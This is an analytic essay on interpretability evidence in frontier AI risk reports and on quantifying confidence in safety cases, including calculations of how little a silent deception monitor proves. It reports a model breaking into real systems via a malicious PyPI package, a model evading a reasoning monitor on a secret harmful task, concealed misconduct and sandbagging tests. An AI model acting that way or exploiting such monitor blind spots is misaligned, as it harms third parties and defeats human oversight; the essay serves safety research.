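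Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in any of the ten patterns, but the sample limits what this finding can show. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most of them and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The results therefore show what happened inside the model during misconduct that other tools had detected, but not how often an NLA would detect misconduct that those tools had missed.

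The same card includes a random sample, but the researchers checked its outputs instead of activations. A grading model scored 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations for deliberate underperformance, and none scored above 1 out of 10. With no cases in 800 transcripts, the rate of visible underperformance is probably below 3 ÷ 800, or about 0.4%. Underperformance that leaves no trace in the text could be more common.

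### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The 186-page Risk Report containing this estimate covers the models Anthropic had by mid-July, including the unreleased Model 2.

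Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its definition of misalignment as a hidden property of a computation, which counts even if the output looks harmless. Anthropic is therefore making a claim about what happens inside its models. It divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: the known kind, an unknown and severe kind that is pervasive, and an unknown and severe kind that depends on context. Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk is then:

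risk = Σₖ P(misalignment of kind k) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm left unmitigated)

Mowshowitz points out that these steps are true by definition. The support has to come from eight claims:

1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
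3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low, though Anthropic is less confident about this.
5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It would be somewhat likely to mitigate such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight routes to catastrophe that it analysed are sufficient.
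8. The risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic gives four main arguments for Claim 3. First, it would have noticed pervasive misalignment in earlier models with similar training, and it noticed none. Second, when researchers deliberately trained a model to be pervasively misaligned, the results were not subtle. Third, a model is unlikely to misbehave in use in ways that never appeared during training. Fourth, the alignment assessment has many chances to find problems, and a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines it.

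The first of these arguments assumes Claim 1, and interpretability is relevant to that claim. The main evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests of covert ability, such as reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions, or misbehaving only on selected occasions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise these tests and hide what it can do, although he thinks the NLA evidence is somewhat reassuring. According to him, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

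The conclusion would probably survive without the NLA evidence. Suppose monitoring would miss severe misalignment 5% of the time in a model without covert abilities and 90% of the time in a model with them. Suppose also that the tests alone justify 90% confidence in Claim 1, and that covert abilities are equally likely in aligned and misaligned models. The overall miss rate is then:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.135

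A clean record therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.135, or 7.4. That ratio would fall to 1.1 if Claim 1 were false, so the argument depends heavily on Claim 1. Interpretability adds only slight support for the claim, because NLA explanations can provide evidence against hidden abilities only by containing no sign of them, and NLAs are not very sensitive. In the hidden-objective game, a clean NLA audit had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Evidence of that strength would raise confidence in Claim 1 from 90% to about 91.5%, and the ratio for the clean record from 7.4 to 8.2.

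More basically, Mowshowitz doubts whether Anthropic would notice misalignment at all. Its models may have had internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and it found only in a later search that these included three incidents in which a model attacked real systems. Taken at face value, the eight claims would have supported a rating of "very low" for the risks they cover. Anthropic chose "low" because the models' conduct had increased its uncertainty.

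### Earlier reports and outside reviews

Interpretability played a similarly small role in earlier reports. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed "Exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of at least seven items under its third claim, alongside model organisms and tests of sabotage ability. The third claim in its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, a forerunner of Claim 1, was that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In April, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models.

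The 2025 pilot report, which focused on Claude Opus 4, found a very low but not negligible risk. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They did not think these two points were enough, so they also analysed each of the main routes to sabotage. The point about ability has much the same role in the argument as Claim 1. It becomes harder to defend as models become more capable, and the safety case then depends more on the remaining arguments.

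An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the pilot. They had access to evidence that the pilot did not include, and Anthropic (2025) showed them everything it had removed from the public version. Both agreed with the pilot's assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about some of its arguments and evidence.

METR had much less information in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents METR as questioning the report's methodology.

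Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they cannot check whether a published NLA explanation is typical, whether explanations of neighbouring tokens contradicted it, or how many transcripts the researchers searched to find it. Access to the underlying material matters more than usual here because NLA explanations are known to contain made-up details.

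### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

In September 2026, Anthropic returned to the cybersecurity incidents in a detailed assessment. Claude models had been told in test prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the real internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

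Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic treated this as the model's belief, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

Its researchers used two interpretability tools, an NLA and the template lens, to check whether the statements were sincere. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. A high score for "fake", for example, would mean that the model was in a state that typically precedes that word. The researchers treated agreement between the tools as meaningful evidence that the model had encoded a concept. For Mythos 5, they concluded that the analyses "weakly suggested" its statements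 might sometimes be more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Agreement between the tools is hard to interpret here because the model was constantly writing about whether its surroundings were real. Both tools could detect the concept of a simulation without revealing whether the model believed it was in one.

Other methods gave clearer results. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident out of context, and the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it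 continued to act outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. It abandoned the original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Neither conclusion depends on the interpretability results. The researchers most trusted the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions, because they had the most experience interpreting these. They were less certain about the replays and the interpretability tools, which are both sensitive to details of the set-up.

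The incident also shows a problem with monitoring based on deception features. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the model never tried to conceal what it had done. Even a perfect deception feature might not have activated while the model broke into a real database. A feature for breaking rules might have been more likely to activate, given what Anthropic had reported about the same model in June. But that finding was not enough warning, since Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

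### Removing the interpretability evidence

One way to classify these uses is to remove the interpretability evidence and see what is left.

| Use | Job | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing test-awareness features in Sonnet 4.5 | Support | Good behaviour in tests, with less idea of how far it depends on recognising them |
| Monitoring features during the training of Mythos Preview | Lead | Searches of the transcripts by other means |
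| Features active while Mythos Preview hid misconduct | Explanation | Transcripts that show the misconduct |
| NLA review of flagged Mythos 5.1 transcripts | Explanation | The flagged behaviour, with less evidence of what the model knew |
| NLA evidence for Claim 1 | Support | Poor results on tests of covert ability |
| NLA and template lens in the Mythos 5 incident | Support | Replays, follow-up questions and the chain of thought |

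None of these uses is a premise. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment comes closest, because the value of every other test depends on how much the model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and few other methods examine that directly. Only the first three rows involve labelled features, and in all three the researchers worked with features that had become active.

### Monitoring what models leave unsaid

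Safety cases may soon have to rely more on interpretability. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

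One reason for the change is that the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mythos 5.1 already showed signs of this when Anthropic instructed it to complete a harmful side task in secret. It wrote very little reasoning, even at the highest effort setting, and in 16% to 17% of attempts it completed the task without raising the suspicion of a monitor that could read that reasoning.

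OpenAI's finding concerns written reasoning. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind studies of features discussed earlier were published as research, not as part of a case for releasing a model. Still, Anthropic's work has had some influence on these labs. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed the case studies that had shaped his thinking, starting with the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

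A monitor that reads activations could be most useful in cases like the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the chain of thought after the fact would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. If developers rely on activation monitors where the chain of thought doesn't reveal misbehaviour, their safety arguments will use the absence of alerts from those monitors as a premise.

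To justify that reliance, they would have to measure the detection rate on episodes in which the text gives no sign of the problem. Such episodes are hard to collect because researchers usually identify misconduct by reading the text. The Mythos 5 transcript is one of the few known cases from outside a staged experiment, and detecting the problem there would prove little, since a monitor that catches only 5% of such episodes could still have caught this one.

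## How safety-case methods score uncertain evidence, with a worked calculation

A safety case usually leads to a claim that is either true or false, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Whoever decides on deployment also needs to know how confident to be in that claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify this confidence. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and checking safety cases, to assess a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. A developer can use the same ideas to work out how much weight to give a silent deception feature as evidence.

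### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced their method in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which called for stricter assessment of evidence and an active search for reasons a case might fail. They want the justification for deployment to be "indefeasible", meaning that the developer has answered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new doubt would change the decision.

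Evidence enters such a case in two steps, which *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates with software testing. The evidence first supports a claim about something measured, namely that engineers tested a program against its requirements and that the tests exercised its code to a specified degree. The second step goes from this to a claim about something useful, namely that the program contains no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault activated it. That step needs a theory of why such tests would expose unreachable code, along with side-claims that state the conditions under which the theory applies.

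For silent features, the measured claim might be that none of the listed deception features passed its threshold in 1,000 sessions, and the useful claim is that the model deceived nobody in those sessions. Getting from the first to the second would require all five premises behind Anthropic's 2024 sketch as side-claims, and no accepted theory yet connects the measurement to the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a wartime example to show how easily this step goes wrong. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. It had data only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The higher figure for the fuselage showed that planes could take hits there and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engine. Similarly, few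 activations of a deception feature do not by themselves mean that the model seldom deceives.

Assurance 2.0 calls a specific reason for doubt a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, and a case based on silent features could face all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model lied while the features were off.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, a logging fault might have dropped weak activations.
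- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its link to the claim. The feature labelled "deception" might respond only to stories about deception.

The developer has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a minor residual doubt. Until then, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it.

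Bloomfield and Rushby also want to know how much the evidence contributed, because a claim may look very probable afterwards merely because it was probable beforehand. They use confirmation measures for this. For a claim C and evidence E, three of them are:

Keynes = log [P(C | E) ÷ P(C)]

Eells = P(C | E) − P(C)

Good = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

Good's measure, which dates from codebreaking in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To use it, an assessor has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which a developer with a reassuring result may not consider.

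Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show the difference with an invented example. After a program passes its tests, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%. A correct program would pass 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one would also pass 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for judging the test results is unreliable, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. Most of the confidence comes from the other inputs, which already made the program 98.5% likely to be correct before the tests. Requiring a specification that is easier to test raises the ratio to about 7.5.

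Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no set minimum for a confirmation measure. Assessors have to choose the minimum themselves, according to how much harm a wrong decision could do.

### Seven uncertain components

Barrett and colleagues worked through one small part of the cyber case in detail. It claims that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. They divided this into detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five, and shutting the model down within one. Each step has its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is representative or reliable. They chose these probabilities for illustration:

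| Step | Claim given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh probability, also 0.8, covers the side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.17. The other method, the sum of doubts, subtracts the components' total doubt from 1 to allow for the worst possible dependence between them. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the confidence is zero.

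To reach 95% confidence in this part of the case, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a probability that high for a claim about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. The complete case has many more components, so each would need an even higher probability.

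Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy a role such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least.

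The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's users and, by the researchers' measure, better calibrated. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

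That consistency shows the procedure is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model share that model's errors. Success on Metaculus also offers limited reassurance, because forecasters there eventually learn whether an event happened, while a developer may never learn whether a monitor missed a deceptive session.

Barrett and colleagues found the numbers more useful for deciding what to work on. They advise dealing first with defeaters that break a step in the reasoning, then ranking the rest by a score:

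priority = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

Each term can also have a weight. Evidence that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. Evidence that companies ignore their shutdown procedures under commercial pressure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85. The team would therefore investigate detection first.

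Based on this experience, they recommend that developers use methods like Assurance 2.0 as models become more capable, because looking for doubts improves a safety case even when the final probability isn't credible. They also want common guidelines for assessing confidence. Finally, they want people from outside the company to challenge the case, because a developer's staff have a motive to find the system safe.

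### Grades instead of probabilities

Other methods describe or grade evidence without assigning a probability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and provides templates for combining them. Silent features would come under "mechanistic" evidence, alongside types such as empirical tests, expert judgement and field data. Reviewers can use these types to see whether a case relies on only one kind of evidence, but not to judge how strong that evidence is. Lee and colleagues also describe the mechanisms inside large neural networks as not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, so their template gives a developer little support for trusting a feature.

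They also note that AI systems often have no stable ground truth for evaluation, so developers argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. An argument from silence is still weak when it is comparative. If a deception feature stays off in both an old model and a new one, and nobody knows its detection rate in either, the comparison provides very little evidence about which model is more honest.

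Mechanistic Validity is a scheme for evaluating claims about the insides of neural networks. Its *Case Study* on SAE features applies criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability research, and grades features as a class "weak" overall in all five areas. Most features remain at the lowest level, "Proposed", and the strongest come close to "Causally suggestive".

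*Case Study* uses a feature labelled "deception" to explain several of the grades. If the label came from a set of deceptive texts, the feature's activation on those texts is circular evidence for the label. A better test would check that the feature stays off for sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions, and would rule out other explanations, such as the feature responding to formal language combined with negation. Researchers also tend to choose the activation threshold after seeing the results, which makes "the feature was off" hard to interpret.

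These are good questions for a safety case, although some of the grades need updating. *Case Study* says that nobody has systematically measured whether separately trained dictionaries contain the same features, but Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, have since done so for several models. Its grades also describe a typical feature, so a developer would have to grade each monitored feature, and even those grades would not be detection rates.

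### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such methods for NASA and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered a single example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway found examples with implausible answers for nine of the twelve.

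In one example, a system's safety claim depends on having a complete list of its hazards. Lowering confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 0.01% reduced confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Methods that average their sub-claims have another problem. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Graydon and Holloway warn that decision-makers could trust "superficially plausible nonsense" because it appears rigorous.

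Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 applies probabilities only to arguments that have already passed a check for logical soundness. An argument with an almost certainly incomplete hazard list would fail this check. If someone applied their method anyway, it would multiply by the 0.01% and give a confidence of 0.009%. They consider the averaging example contrived, because each of the ten parts would have less evidence behind it and so deserve less confidence than the whole.

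In December 2025 they stopped recommending multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both methods give very low confidence for any large argument, largely regardless of its structure. The calculation now depends on how the sub-claims are related. In the cyber example each step relies on the previous one, so multiplying the confidences is still correct. If two sub-claims address the same worry by different means, the assessor multiplies the doubts instead. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, provided that the two fail independently.

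Bloomfield and Rushby give examples for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

The soundness check handles the extreme counterexamples well, but it is a weaker answer to Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that nobody has compared these confidence figures with how systems turned out. The check also requires someone to decide whether a sub-claim with 80% confidence counts as true, and that judgement is as subjective as the number. Barrett and colleagues accept that the absolute values mean little and that the method is better suited to comparing arguments and finding weak points.

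An argument from silent features would probably fail before the calculation. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim of honesty would count as unsupported if there were a one-in-five chance that the dictionary had no suitable feature. The calculation can still show how much silence could add to a case that has other support, and which of its weaknesses matters most.

### One silent session

Suppose a developer monitors a session for deception and no deception feature activates. The value of this result depends on three quantities:

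- s, the detection rate when a suitable feature exists;
- f, the false alarm rate, or the share of honest sessions in which a monitored feature activates;
- m, the chance that the dictionary contains no suitable feature.

Silence occurs in a share 1 − f of honest sessions. In a deceptive session, it occurs if there is no suitable feature, or if there is one and it misses. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is therefore:

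ratio = (1 − f) ÷ [m + (1 − m)(1 − s)]

The inputs below are hypothetical. With f = 0.1, m = 0 and s = 0.4, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the chance of deception was 1% before the session, the odds of honesty rise from 99:1 to 148.5:1, and the chance of deception falls to 0.67%.

| Detection rate s | Ratio if m = 0 | Remaining risk | Ratio if m = 0.2 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.67% | 1.3 | 0.76% |
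| 80% | 4.5 | 0.22% | 2.5 | 0.40% |
| 99% | 90 | 0.01% | 4.3 | 0.23% |
| 100% | No limit | 0% | 4.5 | 0.22% |

With m = 0.2, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, even if the detector is perfect whenever it has a suitable feature and never gives a false alarm. This limit is the most dependable result of the calculation because it doesn't require an estimate of s. To claim a ratio of 100 from the detector's silence, a developer has to show that the chance of a missing feature is below 1%, which is difficult given the omissions that Google DeepMind and others found in feature dictionaries.

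The table also indicates that a developer with a poor detector should improve it before trying to close the last gaps in the dictionary. Starting from s = 0.4 and m = 0.2, halving m raises the ratio only from 1.3 to 1.4, while doubling s raises it to 2.5. Once s reaches 0.99, halving m nearly doubles the ratio, from 4.3 to 8.3.

For the first row with m = 0, a developer could correctly report "We are 99.3% confident that the session was honest," but the confidence was already 99% before anyone looked at a feature. By Eells' measure, the feature evidence contributed 0.0033. "The estimated risk fell from 1% to 0.67%" is a fairer report. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating risks as the chance of harm, because people take more risks when they hear only the chance of a good outcome.

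Neither explanation scores nor label recall gives a value for s. EleutherAI's 42% recall and 90% rejection of inactive features describe how well labels predict activations on ordinary web text, so they do not justify setting s = 0.4 and f = 0.1. Explanation scores cannot give a value for m either, because a feature missing from the dictionary has no label to score.

A small sample of known deceptive sessions gives only a rough estimate of s. If the feature activates in 8 of 20 such sessions, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 19% to 64%. With f = 0.1 and m = 0, the ratio could then be between 1.1 and 2.5. The interval covers only sampling error, and deception in real use may differ from deception in the sample.

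### A thousand silent sessions

A developer can multiply the ratios from separate sessions only if each session is a new and independent chance for the monitor to fail. If the monitor lacks the relevant feature, the sessions are not independent, because the feature is missing in all of them. Multiplying anyway across 1,000 silent sessions would turn even a ratio of 1.5 into about 10¹⁷⁶, which would wrongly appear to settle whether the model is honest.

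Suppose the model deceives in either all of the sessions or none of them, and ignore false alarms for the moment. If a suitable feature exists, it has an independent chance s of activating in each deceptive session. If none exists, the monitor is silent throughout. For n silent sessions:

ratio = 1 ÷ [m + (1 − m)(1 − s)ⁿ]

The term (1 − s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as sessions accumulate, but m stays the same. With s = 0.4 and m = 0.2:

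| Silent sessions | Ratio if every miss were independent | Ratio if a missing feature affects all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 47 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | About 10¹⁶⁷ | 5.0 |

Ten sessions provide nearly all the evidence that 1,000 can. If the model were deceptive, a suitable feature would almost certainly have activated by then. But there may be no such feature, and more sessions cannot test for that. A wrong label, or a feature that training has taught the model to avoid, would limit the evidence in the same way.

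False alarms can make a long silence worth even less. With f = 0.1, a working monitor should go off in about 100 of 1,000 honest sessions. If it never does, the developer should suspect that it isn't working. Assuming that a monitor without a suitable feature never goes off at all, the ratio becomes:

ratio = [m + (1 − m)(1 − f)ⁿ] ÷ [m + (1 − m)(1 − s)ⁿ]

This ratio rises to about 2.6 after six sessions, then falls to 2.3 after ten and 1.02 after fifty. *Too good to be true*, a post on a statistics blog, discusses a similar claim that as more witnesses agree in a police line-up, their agreement eventually becomes no more reliable than a guess. The post expresses doubt about this and suggests that it depends on an independence assumption. The fall in the ratio here also depends on an assumption, about false alarms. If a monitor without a suitable feature gave false alarms as often as a working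 one, the ratio would instead approach 5 and stay there, which is also far below 10¹⁶⁷.

The calculation also assumes that a dishonest model deceives in every session, which overstates the evidence if the model deceives less often. If it would have deceived in only one of the thousand sessions, the other 999 provide no evidence, because the model would have been honest in them either way. The ratio is then about 1.5, the same as for a single session.

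Aviation has a related problem. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a system that has run for n hours without failure has, without other information, only about a 50% chance of running for another n. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers manage with far less testing because the design and its verification already give them good reasons to think that the system contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. A silent monitor needs similar support from tests on known deception before a long record of silence can be strong evidence.

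To get past the limit of 5, a developer needs evidence that would fail for a different reason. Bloomfield and Rushby express the contribution of a second piece of evidence, E₂, after a first, E₁, as:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

E₂ contributes a lot when it would be expected if the claim were true but surprising given E₁ alone. After ten silent sessions, even a deceptive model would produce an eleventh 99% of the time, so if we again ignore false alarms, the eleventh adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

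A monitor that reads the model's written output could add much more. Suppose it misses 30% of deceptive sessions and the features miss 68%, as they do with s = 0.4 and m = 0.2. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.30 × 0.68, or about 20%, of deceptive sessions, which gives a ratio of 4.9 from a single session. If the features miss every session that the output monitor misses, both miss 30%, and the ratio is 3.3, the same as with the output monitor alone. A developer can test which assumption is closer by running both monitors on the same known cases of deception and counting the sessions that both miss.
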